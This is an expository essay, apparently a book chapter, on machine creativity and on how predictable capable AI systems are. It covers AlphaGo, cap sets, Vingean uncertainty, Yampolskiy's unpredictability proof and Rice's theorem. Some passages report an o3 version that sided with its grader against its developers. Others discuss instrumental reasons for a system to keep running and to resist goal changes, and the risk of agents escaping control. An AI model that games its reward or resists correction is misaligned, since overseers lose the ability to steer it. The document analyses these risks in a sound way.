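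Turing's comparison with an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor, comes closer to Lovelace's point. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought most human minds resembled the small pile, because an idea presented to them produces less than one new idea on average. In a few minds, a single idea can grow into a whole theory. If each idea leads to *r* others on average, and *r* is below 1, the expected total including the first is

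1/(1 − *r*).

This gives 2 ideas when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. When *r* is above 1, the expected total has no limit. Turing asked whether a machine could reach that stage. He admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument, but it does make originality a matter of degree. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture received only the problem and produced a complete proof, which is much more than the engine Lovelace described could do with an order.

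### Wiener and Samuel on what goes into a machine

Mendon-Plasek writes in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* that people often justified early machine learning by its apparent capacity for originality. The mathematician Norbert Wiener also saw this capacity in learning machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations, and that this makes them both effective and dangerous. He rejected the popular belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them.

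Wiener's main evidence came from checkers programs. A simple program of the time scored moves by factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, with fixed weights. A learning program also went back over earlier games to find the weights that best distinguished wins from losses. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, such a program could beat the person who had written it. People who had played against these programs told Wiener that they showed originality in their tactics and in the weights they arrived at. The programs were still clumsy at finishing a game they were winning, because they used the same strategy from start to finish.

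Arthur Samuel had written a program of this kind at IBM, and it learned to beat him, according to the philosopher Margaret Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009). But in a reply to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960, Samuel denied that a machine could do what Wiener claimed. *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, on the website Today in Science History, reproduces part of the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, apart from rare malfunctions, puts out nothing that was not put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Anyone who disagreed, he wrote, must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

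The disagreement depends partly on what "put in" means. Samuel supplied the factors and the learning procedure, and the rest came from the games, so in one sense everything that came out had been put in. But Samuel didn't know which weights worked best, so he couldn't have put that knowledge in. Similarly, someone who asks a computer to multiply two fifty-digit numbers puts in both numbers without knowing the product. People can accept that they learn something new from a calculation without believing in magic or doubting human will, so Samuel's two alternatives leave out the most likely one.

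Samuel's argument was stronger on intentions. He gave his program the aim of winning, and learning did not change it. Wiener's evidence concerned the program's knowledge of checkers and does not show that it had its own purposes. Their positions are largely compatible for a program like Samuel's.

Samuel's and Wiener's views are harder to reconcile for language models. Nobody writes the rules that turn developers' aims into a trained model's behaviour. The late version of o3 that sided with its grader against its developers did so because of a tendency that, as far as anyone knows, nobody had specified. Samuel did not live to see such systems. In later comments on Wiener's work, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he still described Wiener's concern with the dangers of automation as an "obsession".

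### Silver's verdict on a chess program

Nate Silver makes a version of this argument about a chess computer's moves in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). He wrote that people should "probably not" call the computer creative, because it found the moves mostly through the brute force of its calculating speed. It also was not limited by preconceptions about the right way to play. Scherer quotes this passage and applies the same explanation to C-Path, but it fits badly there because C-Path's designers, not the program, had set aside the pathologists' habits.

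Silver's reasoning is persuasive partly because a feat seems less impressive once people know how it works. Scherer describes how, after a computer beat the world chess champion, people concluded that chess had never required intelligence. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more.

Explaining how a machine produced an idea doesn't show that the machine wasn't creative, because people's ideas have explanations too. Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, traces human creativity to everyday abilities such as memory, perception and self-criticism. If understanding these abilities showed that nobody was creative, the word would apply only to things that psychologists had not yet explained. Turing made a similar point by comparing the mind to an onion whose skins are mechanical functions. Someone who strips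 them all away may find no "real" mind underneath.

Still, some explanations count against creativity. In *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, Duede reports general agreement among philosophers that an approach is not creative if it depends mainly on guessing, luck, a random process or brute force. He gives the example of adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on make 50 pairs that each add to 101, so the total is 5,050. A computer that adds the numbers one at a time gets the same total without using a pattern. A person who did this on paper would not be creative either, so Silver's objection to brute force applies to people as well as machines.

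The term "brute force" also fits some machines much better than others. It fairly describes most of what Deep Blue did. It is less accurate for AlphaGo, whose network picked out a few promising moves, and it hardly describes how Claude Fable found the Jacobian counterexample, since trying maps at random would almost certainly have failed.

Freedom from hang-ups is a stranger reason to deny that a machine is creative. Silver adds that a human player would have needed "the creativity and confidence to see beyond the conventional thinking". By this reasoning, looking past convention is creative in a person, but the same result in a machine is part of the reason not to call it creative.

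If creativity means overcoming something, a program that never learned a convention shows no creativity by breaking it, just as a person with no fear of heights shows no courage by climbing a ladder. But AlphaGo's network had learned from human games that people would almost never play move 37, and its search chose the move anyway. By this standard, AlphaGo has a better claim to creativity than Deep Blue, and a language model that departs from what most people write might too.

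Having no hang-ups about unconventional moves does not help a chess player much by itself. Beginners have none, and most of their unconventional moves are bad. A player, whether human or machine, also needs some way to recognise the few that are good. Deep Blue did this by calculating, while people do it partly by judgement.

### Boden's kinds of creativity

Boden calls an idea or object creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. An idea can be new to the person who has it or new to history. In *Macbeth*, Shakespeare describes sleep as knitting up a ravelled sleeve. If a twelve-year-old girl who had never read the play thought of the same comparison, Boden would call her creative, even though Shakespeare had the idea first. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that were new to the program but already known to Go players.

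Boden also distinguishes three ways of reaching a new idea:

- *Combination* joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to the solar system. The result is surprising because it is improbable, like an outsider winning a horse race.
- *Exploration* finds something new within an existing style of thinking, such as a type of painting or a theory in chemistry. Boden compares it to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was on the map all along.
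- *Transformation* changes the rules of the style, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Chemists had assumed that carbon atoms in organic molecules form strings, until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene is a ring.

In 2009, Boden thought combining ideas was the hardest kind of creativity for computers. A program can pair ideas endlessly, but it needs a great deal of knowledge about the world to identify the interesting pairs. One of the best programs at the time, JAPE, used a network of more than 30,000 units of vocabulary to generate riddles such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer."

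Language models have much more of the knowledge that JAPE lacked, so this obstacle is now a good deal smaller. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture applied existing number theory to a problem about points in a plane, which looks like combination. But a model may not use the knowledge it has. Recent models usually compare time to a river, although their training data contains many other metaphors.

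Programs had more success with exploration. A family of programs called BACON rediscovered several laws of physics, including one of Kepler's laws of planetary motion, from earlier scientists' measurements. Critics objected that the programmers had designed BACON to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest. Scientists such as Galileo first had to ask whether mathematics describes nature at all, which was arguably the greater achievement.

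Transformation raises Lovelace's objection again, since a program seems unable to go beyond its own rules. Boden replies that a program can contain rules for changing its other rules, as evolutionary algorithms do. Some critics answer that even these programs can't acquire a fundamentally new ability, such as a first sense organ, because programmers decide in advance what kinds of data they can receive. Boden's counterexample is a circuit that Bird and Layzell evolved as an oscillator, which turned out to work as a radio receiver and so had gained a sensor that nobody planned. Boden concedes that this depended on accidental conditions in the laboratory and may be impossible to do on purpose.

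The border between exploration and transformation is also unclear, because even a trivial change to the rules makes something new possible. People have to judge whether a change is superficial or fundamental, and whether the result is valuable. For reasons like these, Boden does not think science alone can identify creative ideas, and she leaves open whether computers are "really" creative.

### Judging the result, the process or the agent

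*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to people judging different things. A *functionalist* account considers only whether the output is new, surprising and valuable. An *ontological* account also considers how the output came about, what surroundings influenced it and what kind of agent produced it. Shells and leaves can pass the functionalist test by being new, surprising and beautiful, even though no agent designed them.

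Franceschelli and Musolesi conclude that agents built on language models are already creative in the functionalist sense, through combination and exploration but not transformation. They argue that a language model draws its outputs from a probability distribution over human language, so it cannot leave the space that human writing defines. If the training examples all lie on a line, the model can produce new points between them or further along, but not points off the line.

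This describes training on human text better than it describes reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever succeeds, even if a person would be unlikely to write it. Franceschelli and Musolesi mention fine-tuning as a possible exception. The new code in the Unique Games proof may be an example, though mathematicians would first have to decide whether it changes the rules of their field or is an odd construction within them. Franceschelli and Musolesi also acknowledge that nobody knows how to test for transformation systematically, and that doing so may be impossible.

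van der Schaar Lab's *Creativity in Machine Learning* offers a more practical criterion. It describes transformation as revising the problem itself, and holds that AI models struggle with this unless they gain further capabilities. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made a similar complaint in 1887, in a passage that *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* quotes, when he wrote that a reasoning machine "cannot find its own problems". The best-known mathematical results of 2026 do not refute Peirce. They solved problems that people had posed, often decades earlier.

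Franceschelli and Musolesi find that agents fall short on the ontological account because they have no interest of their own in a task, their experiences do not change the underlying model, and they do not act intentionally. These are real differences from people, but the first two are doubtful requirements for creativity. Painters have produced great work for money on subjects a patron chose, and a poet who lost the ability to form new memories might still write an original poem. Intention is a more plausible requirement, but it is also the hardest to check, because Franceschelli and Musolesi connect it with consciousness.

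Duede separates a creative result from a creative approach, and adds *disciplinary creativity*, the creative use of a field's expertise on a problem that its experts value. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They used mathematical reasoning to reduce infinitely many cases to a finite list, then had a computer check the list. Duede considers the proof disciplinary creativity because the computer carried out a plan that mathematicians had devised.

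His contrasting example concerns *cap sets*. A cap set is a collection of equally long lists of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For lists of length 1, the largest cap set has two members, because 0, 1 and 2 add up to 3. For length 8, there are 6,561 lists and about 10¹⁹⁷⁵ possible collections, so no computer can try them all. The largest known cap set for this length had 496 members until 2023, when Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues used a language model to find one with 512.

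The method was a loop that ran about a million times. The model wrote a short program that ranked the lists by how desirable each was to include in the set. The researchers' software built a set from this ranking, checked that it was valid and scored it by size. It then prompted the model with some of the best programs so far to write a better one. The model had trained on computer code, with no special training in mathematics, and only the checker contained anything specific to cap sets. Duede accepts that the approach was probably creative in some sense, perhaps as engineering, but not that it was creative as mathematics.

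His account fits the cap set result better than the unit distance result. In the unit distance case, the model relied on advanced number theory, but no mathematician had applied it. Duede's worry that AI will push human experts away from the centre of science therefore still applies, even though mathematical expertise remained essential.

### A Go move and a cap set compared

The table applies these tests to AlphaGo's move 37 and the cap set with 512 members.

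| Test | Move 37 | Cap set |
|---|---|---|
| Could the developers have specified it beforehand? | No | No |
| Did brute force find it? | Only partly, since learned habits guided the search | Only partly, since each round built on the best earlier programs |
| Did the system go against a convention it had learned? | Yes | Not as far as anyone knows |
| Was it new to history? | Almost certainly, in that position | Yes |
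| Which of Boden's three kinds was it? | Exploration | Exploration |
| Is the output new, surprising and valuable? | Yes | Yes, though it was probably less of a shock |
| Did the system have interests and intentions of its own? | Probably not | Probably not |
| Did the system use expertise specific to the field? | Yes, from Go games | Hardly any |

Some of these answers depend on how one describes the case. Move 37 is exploration if the rules of Go define the space, because the move was legal and the rules stayed the same. If the space is instead defined by how professionals played in 2016, the move broke a convention and begins to look like transformation.

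Scherer's word "illusion" is therefore only partly right. AlphaGo probably had neither the courage nor the imagination that someone might see in move 37. But these results really are new and valuable. Anyone can check that the cap set is valid and has 512 members, whatever they think of the system that found it.

### Why surprise matters whichever definition is right

A machine can do harm without a will of its own, though Samuel found the lack of one reassuring. Wiener imagined a program that maximises a bottle factory's production. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The program is not creative by any of these definitions, and its purpose came entirely from its owner. Wiener warned that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started must be sure they have given it the purpose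 they really want, not "a colorful imitation of it".

The danger in this example depends on timing. If people need a time *u* to understand what a machine is doing and a further time *a* to stop it, they can prevent the harm only if

*u* + *a* < *h*,

where *h* is the time until the harm becomes irreversible. Creativity does not appear in this condition, although an unfamiliar strategy will usually make *u* longer. With move 37 the delay did not matter, because the worst possible outcome was a lost game. Nor did it matter for the cap set, which the software checked before anyone used it. An agent with access to a company's live database may leave its owner only seconds.

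The definitions are more useful for deciding which precautions to take. Franceschelli and Musolesi warn that an agent with real interests of its own might deviate from what people ask of it and escape their control. So some of the traits that current systems lack, and would need to be creative in the fuller sense, would also make them harder to direct.

Boden's distinction between exploration and transformation matters for testing. While a system explores a known space, testers can list the kinds of thing it might do, even if they can't predict which it will do. A chess program's next move may surprise them, but it will be a legal move. Such a list helps much less when a system finds a possibility outside the space its designers had in mind. Layzell could have listed every way to connect the ten transistors on the board, but that list would not have included the radio signals from nearby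 computers.

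## What can be known in advance about a more capable system

In chess, unlike in Layzell's experiment, the rules fix every possible move in advance. Yet a weaker player can't predict which one a stronger player will choose.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into the same difficulty when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, because an author cannot work out what a much cleverer character would do. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI, quotes the editor John Campbell's rejection letter, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

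Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, argues that anyone who could say exactly where Deep Blue would move could play chess at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So people who play worse than Deep Blue cannot predict all of its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that this holds only if the game is too complicated for perfect play and the person predicts without a machine's help.

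People who cannot predict a stronger player's moves can still predict who will win. In the essay on Read the Sequences that contains the airport example, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player who tries to guess either man's next move can only look for the best move, and so makes the same guess for both. Believing that Kasparov is better doesn't change these guesses, but it does lead the weak player to predict that Kasparov will win.

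### Measuring uncertainty about moves and results

As a program becomes more capable, observers become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their final outcome. Arbital calls this combination *Vingean uncertainty*.

Information theory can put numbers on both. The *surprisal* of an event with probability *p* is log₂(1/*p*) bits, the same quantity that measured how much an expert would learn from Gowers's first hint. An event with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. *Entropy* is the surprisal an observer should expect on average:

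*H* = Σ *pᵢ* log₂(1/*pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the probability of possibility *i*.

Suppose an observer thinks a chess program will make one of eight moves and considers them equally likely. Each has a surprisal of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the entropy is 3 bits. The observer also gives the program a 99% chance of winning. The entropy of the result is

0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 ≈ 0.08 bits.

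If each of the program's next 40 moves is as uncertain as this one, the whole sequence has an entropy of 120 bits, the same as a choice among about 10³⁶ equally likely sequences. The uncertainty about who will win is still 0.08 bits.

These figures describe the observer's forecast, which may be a bad one. A forecaster is *well calibrated* if events given a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time. Arbital points out that anyone can be well calibrated in chess by giving each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5%, since exactly one of them will happen. That forecast has an entropy of 4.3 bits. Narrowing it to eight equally likely moves lowers the entropy to 3 bits, but doing so while staying calibrated takes some knowledge of chess.

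### Skilled surprise and noise

Yudkowsky devised a thought experiment in which a weak player writes down a probability for each move Kasparov might make, and a computer then picks a move at random using those probabilities. Arbital's version replaces Kasparov with Deep Blue and calls the random player RandomBlue. In each position, the forecaster has the same beliefs about Deep Blue's next move as about RandomBlue's, so the entropy is the same. But the forecaster expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. RandomBlue plays worse than the forecaster because it only sometimes chooses the best move the forecaster can see, which the forecaster would always choose.

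The two opponents' surprises also mean opposite things. Suppose Deep Blue could give up its queen, and the forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that this is brilliant and a 95% chance that it is a blunder. Deep Blue will certainly do it if it is brilliant, and will do it by mistake 1% of the time if it is a blunder. The forecaster therefore expects the sacrifice with a probability of

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6%.

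If Deep Blue gives up its queen, the probability that the move is brilliant rises from 5% to 0.05/0.0595, or about 84%. RandomBlue gives up its queen equally often, about 6% of the time, but does so whether the move is good or bad. The probability that its sacrifice is brilliant so stays at 5%, and the forecaster can probably take the queen safely.

The 84% figure depends heavily on how reliable Deep Blue is. If Deep Blue blundered in this way 5% of the time instead of 1%, the figure would be about 51%. Kasparov misjudged the rook move because he underestimated the chance that a bug had caused it.

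A forecaster can assign the same probabilities to Deep Blue's and RandomBlue's moves, yet make opposite forecasts for the game. Given enough time, the forecaster could calculate RandomBlue's chances of winning from the move probabilities alone. This does not work for Deep Blue, because those probabilities leave out the fact that the same skilled search chooses all its moves. A forecaster who could instantly work out everything that follows from Deep Blue's program would not be uncertain about its moves.

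Nobody can work out from the rules of chess whether White can force a win. *Belief and Incompleteness* illustrates the point with two computer agents about to play. They agree that they know the rules, conclude that they must therefore know whether White can force a win, and decide that there is no reason to play.

Unskilled players can also make unpredictable moves that lead to a predictable result. Someone who picks legal moves at random is harder to predict than Kasparov and will almost certainly lose. An observer who knows only that a player's moves are surprising can't tell whether to expect a win or a loss.

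### Options that nobody can list

Yudkowsky calls a system *cognitively uncontainable* when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind. This depends on the people and the setting. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but can be quite sure that the program will not knock the board over. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player is cognitively containable for a novice who knows the basic strategy, because the novice can also play perfectly.

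Alignment Forum's *Rich domain* defines a rich domain as one with too many irregular possibilities for people to search for all the best strategies, where what people know about how it works does not let them easily rule things out. It ranks tic-tac-toe in the real world as harder to contain than chess or Go as pure games. A machine that plays tic-tac-toe on a physical computer might make use of its surroundings, as Layzell's circuits did, and the rules of the game would then no longer limit what it can do.

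A stronger form of the idea concerns strategies that people would not recognise as good even if they saw them in advance. Yudkowsky's example is again the air conditioner in the 11th century. LessWrong's *Strong uncontainability* collects arguments about how common such cases are. One reason to expect them is that people know little about some subjects, such as human psychology, where earlier discoveries have often been surprising. But people know other subjects well enough to set limits. For instance, chemists can be confident that no system, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals.

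The mathematical results of 2026 mostly fit the weaker form. Hardly anyone had seriously considered the number fields in the unit distance proof, but experts quickly recognised that the construction worked. The Riemann proof is closer to the strong form because nobody could follow the whole argument at first, though a computer could still check it. Mathematics is unusual in allowing this kind of check. An 11th-century builder could have checked an air conditioner only by building it and turning it on.

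A system can be uncontainable without being more capable than people. Yudkowsky observes that it may be searching a region of possible solutions that people find hard to handle, and he thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. For example, Thompson's evolutionary algorithm contained no knowledge of electronics and could not have designed an ordinary radio, but it produced a circuit that puzzled the engineer who ran the algorithm.

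This weakens Yampolskiy's rule of thumb for estimating surprise as proportional to the difference in intelligence between the observer and the system. It also matters for Scherer's argument, which does not distinguish a more capable system with a known goal from one that is merely searching somewhere unfamiliar. The actions of both are harder to predict, but only with the first can the observer be more confident about the outcome.

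### Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability

Yampolskiy turns the argument about stronger players into a proof by contradiction. It concerns superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person.

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. The person can then make the same decisions.
3. This makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. That contradicts the definition, so the supposition is false.

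At most, this rules out predicting every decision. Many single decisions are easy to predict. A superintelligence that wants to give the right answer to 7 × 8 will say 56, and knowing this does not make anyone superintelligent. Even very accurate prediction is compatible with the proof. Suppose an observer has a 95% chance of predicting each move of a chess program, independently of the others. The chance of predicting 40 moves in a row is

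0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%.

Anyone who played these predicted moves would differ from the program about twice per game, which could easily be enough to lose. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict better than random guessing, and claims only that they cannot predict "precisely and consistently".

Step 3 also assumes that the person works alone and in the same time as the system. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asked whether someone could work through Deep Blue's program on paper. They could in principle, but at one position per minute, a single second of Deep Blue's search would take about 380 years. A second computer makes this practical, as Hyatt showed when Crafty reproduced Deep Blue's bishop move within half a minute. The person who reads the answer off the screen has not become a better chess player, so the contradiction disappears. If the person and the computer are instead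 counted together as being as capable as the system, the proof shows only that an observer needs enough computing power, and developers usually have as much as the system they built uses.

A more capable observer does not always find prediction easy, although the proof may also suggest otherwise. Stockfish and Leela play far better than the amateurs on Lichess, but they matched fewer than half of those players' moves. To predict a weaker player, an observer has to know which mistakes that player makes, and skill at chess does not provide that knowledge.

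*Vingean agency* describes the uncertainty as a relation between two parties. If Bob thinks Alice knows everything he knows and more, he can predict her only through her goals. If Bob learns enough to calculate what she will do, this uncertainty disappears, although Alice has not changed. Similarly, ants that reliably find the food in a kitchen may seem mysterious to one person but mechanical to another who knows how they do it. The argument from stronger players therefore does not show that unpredictability is a permanent property of a machine.

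Yampolskiy concludes that AI can be made safer but never completely safe. The proof alone does not rule out complete safety, because showing that a system will never do a particular harmful thing may not require predicting everything else it does. For example, a chess program connected only to a screen will not delete a database, whichever move it chooses.

Yampolskiy's better argument is that many paths lead to any desired result, and most of them have bad side effects. A visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport can predict that they will arrive, but not whether the friend will run a red light on the way. Even when an observer can reliably predict the outcome they asked about, that doesn't let them predict side effects they didn't think to ask about.

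### Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility

Yampolskiy also cites two limits from the theory of computation. According to *Rice's theorem*, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial behaviour. Behaviour here means what a program does, not how its code is written, and a behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not.

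Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever output the word "delete". For any program *P*, we could write a new program that runs *P* silently and outputs "delete" if *P* finishes. The checker's answer about the new program would also reveal whether *P* ever finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this correctly for every *P*, so the checker cannot exist.

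It can be hard to tell what even a short program will do. Someone could write one that tests numbers one after another for a violation of the Riemann hypothesis and stops if it finds one. A programmer could read every line, but until the hypothesis was proved in November 2026, nobody could be certain that the program would run forever. The proof is consistent with Rice's theorem, which rules out a single method that works for every program but not a correct answer about a particular one.

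The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", or one that considers only programs with a fixed time limit, which it can run until the limit. A fixed sum like C-Path's is even easier to check. No checker works on every program, but developers who want a guarantee about one system can look for a proof about that system, or build it so that a proof is easy.

*Computational irreducibility*, an idea of the scientist Stephen Wolfram, means that a process has no shortcut for predicting its later states. The only way to find the state of such a process after a million steps is to do about a million steps of work. Yudkowsky gives an example of a process that does have a shortcut. A coin starts with heads showing and turns over every minute. After 100 minutes it shows heads again, because 100 is even, and nobody has to imagine all 100 turns to know this.

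Someone can predict even an irreducible program by running a copy of it on a faster computer. If the computer is twice as fast and both start together, the copy finishes when the original is halfway through. But the copy needs the same inputs, and an agent that browses the web receives many of its inputs only as it runs.

An irreducible process can also be predictable in outline. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that people can predict the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible physical processes without following the small details. A comment on *Vingean agency* gives a similar example, a helium balloon. Helium is less dense than air, so people can predict that the balloon will rise without calculating the path of a single molecule.

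Both limits would hold even if every computer thought exactly like a person. Rice's theorem applies to any checking program, however powerful, and equally to programs full of human rules of thumb. Wolfram's examples are tiny programs that do no searching or problem-solving. The online edition of his book, Wolfram Science, remarks that people tend to attribute complex behaviour to some underlying freedom, because unpredictability seems implausible in something that just follows definite rules. Scherer's explanation makes a related assumption by attributing unpredictability to machines' freedom from human limits.

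### When capability makes actions easier to predict

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict a chess computer. An observer can work from the physics of its parts, or from its program, assuming that it runs as designed. The third way, which Dennett called the intentional stance, is to treat the computer as rational, ask what it is trying to achieve and what information it has, and predict that it will make the best move. He thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in either of the first two ways.

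Dennett lists conditions under which an observer cannot predict a computer's move by working out the best one. The observer may not know the computer's goals or information, there may be no single best move, or the observer may be too weak a player to find one. The observer also cannot predict malfunctions this way, because the method assumes that the computer is well designed and working properly.

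When none of these problems arises, a more capable system is easier to predict. Suppose a position has eight legal moves and one of them wins at once. A beginner notices it half the time and otherwise picks one of the other seven at random. The entropy of the beginner's move is

1 + 0.5 × log₂ 7 ≈ 2.4 bits.

If a master finds the winning move 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random, the entropy of the master's choice is only about 0.11 bits. Greater skill has removed most of the uncertainty, but only for an observer who can also see the winning move. More generally, the better something is at achieving its goals, the better people can predict its actions from those goals, according to LessWrong's definition of agency.

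Forced moves are the simplest case. A chess player who is in check and has only one legal move will play it, whether that player is a child or Stockfish.

When a game is solved, the best play and its result are known, but the moves are predictable only where there is one best move. Checkers is a draw with perfect play, but a perfect player may have many moves that keep the draw, and an observer cannot tell which it will pick without knowing how it breaks ties. *Practice makes perfect*, an article in the mathematics magazine *Plus*, describes a perfect game of chess as one in which both players could foresee every move and the ending, which is too strong if several moves are equally good.

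Some steps are useful for so many goals that an observer may be able to predict them without knowing the goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A system whose goal lies some way in the future usually has a reason to keep running, since it can then do more to achieve the goal. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, because after a change it would stop working towards the present one. Bostrom argues that such predictions become more useful as systems become more intelligent, because more intelligent systems are more likely to recognise these reasons.

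But a reason to do something can be outweighed by a stronger one. A system that has to finish a report by noon may have no reason to keep running after that, and one that can complete its task only by using up its battery may do so. Bostrom lists exceptions to the reason for keeping a goal, such as a system that adopts a new goal so that others will trust it to honour a bargain. Instrumental convergence therefore supports broad expectations about what many capable systems will tend to do, but it is little help in predicting a particular system's next action.

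### Why predicting the outcome depends on knowing the goal

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program. The same skill aimed at losing would make a loss just as predictable. Let *g* be the probability that an observer is right about a system's goal and *s* the probability that the system achieves whatever it aims for. If the only alternative is the opposite goal, the outcome the observer predicts will happen with probability

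*g* × *s* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *s*).

With *g* = 1 and *s* = 0.99, this gives the 99% in the earlier example. If *g* is only 0.8, the probability falls to about 79%, and the entropy of the outcome rises from 0.08 to about 0.73 bits. At that value of *g*, raising *s* from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the probability only from 74% to 79%, and even with a system that never fails, it is only 80%. If *g* is below one half, greater skill makes the predicted outcome less likely.

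Real goals are rarely exact opposites, and a mistaken goal may produce some of what people wanted. But how much an observer can infer from a system's capability still depends on how well they know its goal. Yampolskiy concedes that in most real cases people may not know a system's overall goal precisely, or may know it only in abstract terms, such as making the world better.

Bostrom describes two ways to predict a system's final goals. If its designers can give it a goal that it will stably pursue, an observer can predict that goal from what they intended. If they build it from a human template, such as a detailed copy of a brain, it may inherit that person's motives. Neither method works very well for a trained language model. Developers choose the rewards, but a model may learn to pursue something else that earns them, as the late version of o3 did when it sided with its grader. Models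 also inherit some human habits from their training text, but not others.

Arbital suggests inferring a system's goal from its record. If the results of its past actions all fit one short description, such as winning chess games, observers can guess that this is its goal and expect its future actions to have similar results. This works well for a chess program, which meets the same kind of situation every time. But observers can't use it to distinguish a model that seeks reward from one that follows its developers, because both have the same record until the grader's scores differ from what the developers want.

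## How predictable AI systems are when measured

An observer who knows a system's goal can still predict it badly if the system doesn't do the same thing twice. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question in 80% of runs and "no" in the rest. Someone who always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time, and nobody who knows only the model and the question can do better. Running the model once and using its answer as a forecast of the next run is worse, because two runs agree with a probability of only

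0.8² + 0.2² = 68%.

How consistently a system acts therefore limits how well anyone can predict its actions. The same is true of people, whose judgement is less consistent than most managers think.

### Noise in human judgement

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used *noise* to mean unwanted variation in judgements that should be the same. A bathroom scale is noisy if it gives two different readings when someone steps on it twice, whereas one that always shows four pounds too little is biased.

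In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) had about 70 professionals at one financial organisation and 50 at another value the same few cases independently. They measured the difference between two people's values as a percentage of the average of the two, so values of $600 and $1,000 differ by 50%. Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%, but the average differences at the two organisations were 48% and 60%. People with at least five years in the job disagreed about as much as everyone else.

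Kahneman later wrote a book, also called *Noise*, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. They found a median difference of 55% between the prices insurance underwriters set for identical policies, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). For claims adjusters the figure was 43%. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

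These figures compare different people, so they do not measure consistency in the sense used here. A harsh judge and a lenient one may give different sentences for the same case, even if each would give the same sentence every time. The book calls variation within one person *occasion noise*. Kahneman and colleagues cite two examples. When software developers estimated the time for the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71% on average. When pathologists assessed the same biopsies twice, their two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These within-person figures are the fairer comparison for one model that answers the same question twice.

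Scherer's list of human limits leaves out noise. A machine without noise is easier to predict than a person, so the absence of this limit counts against his conclusion.

### A formula that beat the person it copied

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested whether removing a person's inconsistency would improve their judgements. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that came closest to their ratings. Each formula was fitted without the true diagnoses, so it could only imitate the psychologist's ratings.

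For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula copying their judgments agreed better with the true diagnoses than they did. Even when Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas did better than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

The reason is easiest to see in the averages for all the psychologists. Accuracy here is the correlation with the true diagnosis. The copy's accuracy is

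*G* × *E*,

where *G* (0.68) is how closely the copy matches the best possible weighted sum, and *E* (0.46) is how well that best sum predicts the diagnosis. This gives 0.31. The psychologist's accuracy is

*G* × *E* × *S* + *extra*,

where *S* (0.77) is how closely the psychologist follows the copied rule, and the extra part comes from insights that no weighted sum can express. This gives 0.24 + 0.05, or about 0.29 (Goldberg reports 0.28, the difference being due to rounding). The psychologists lost more by departing from their own rule than they gained from their insights.

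The improvement was small, though. A simple formula based on actual diagnoses reached 0.44, so information about outcomes helped much more than consistency did. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave 0.35, and a copy of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the noise.

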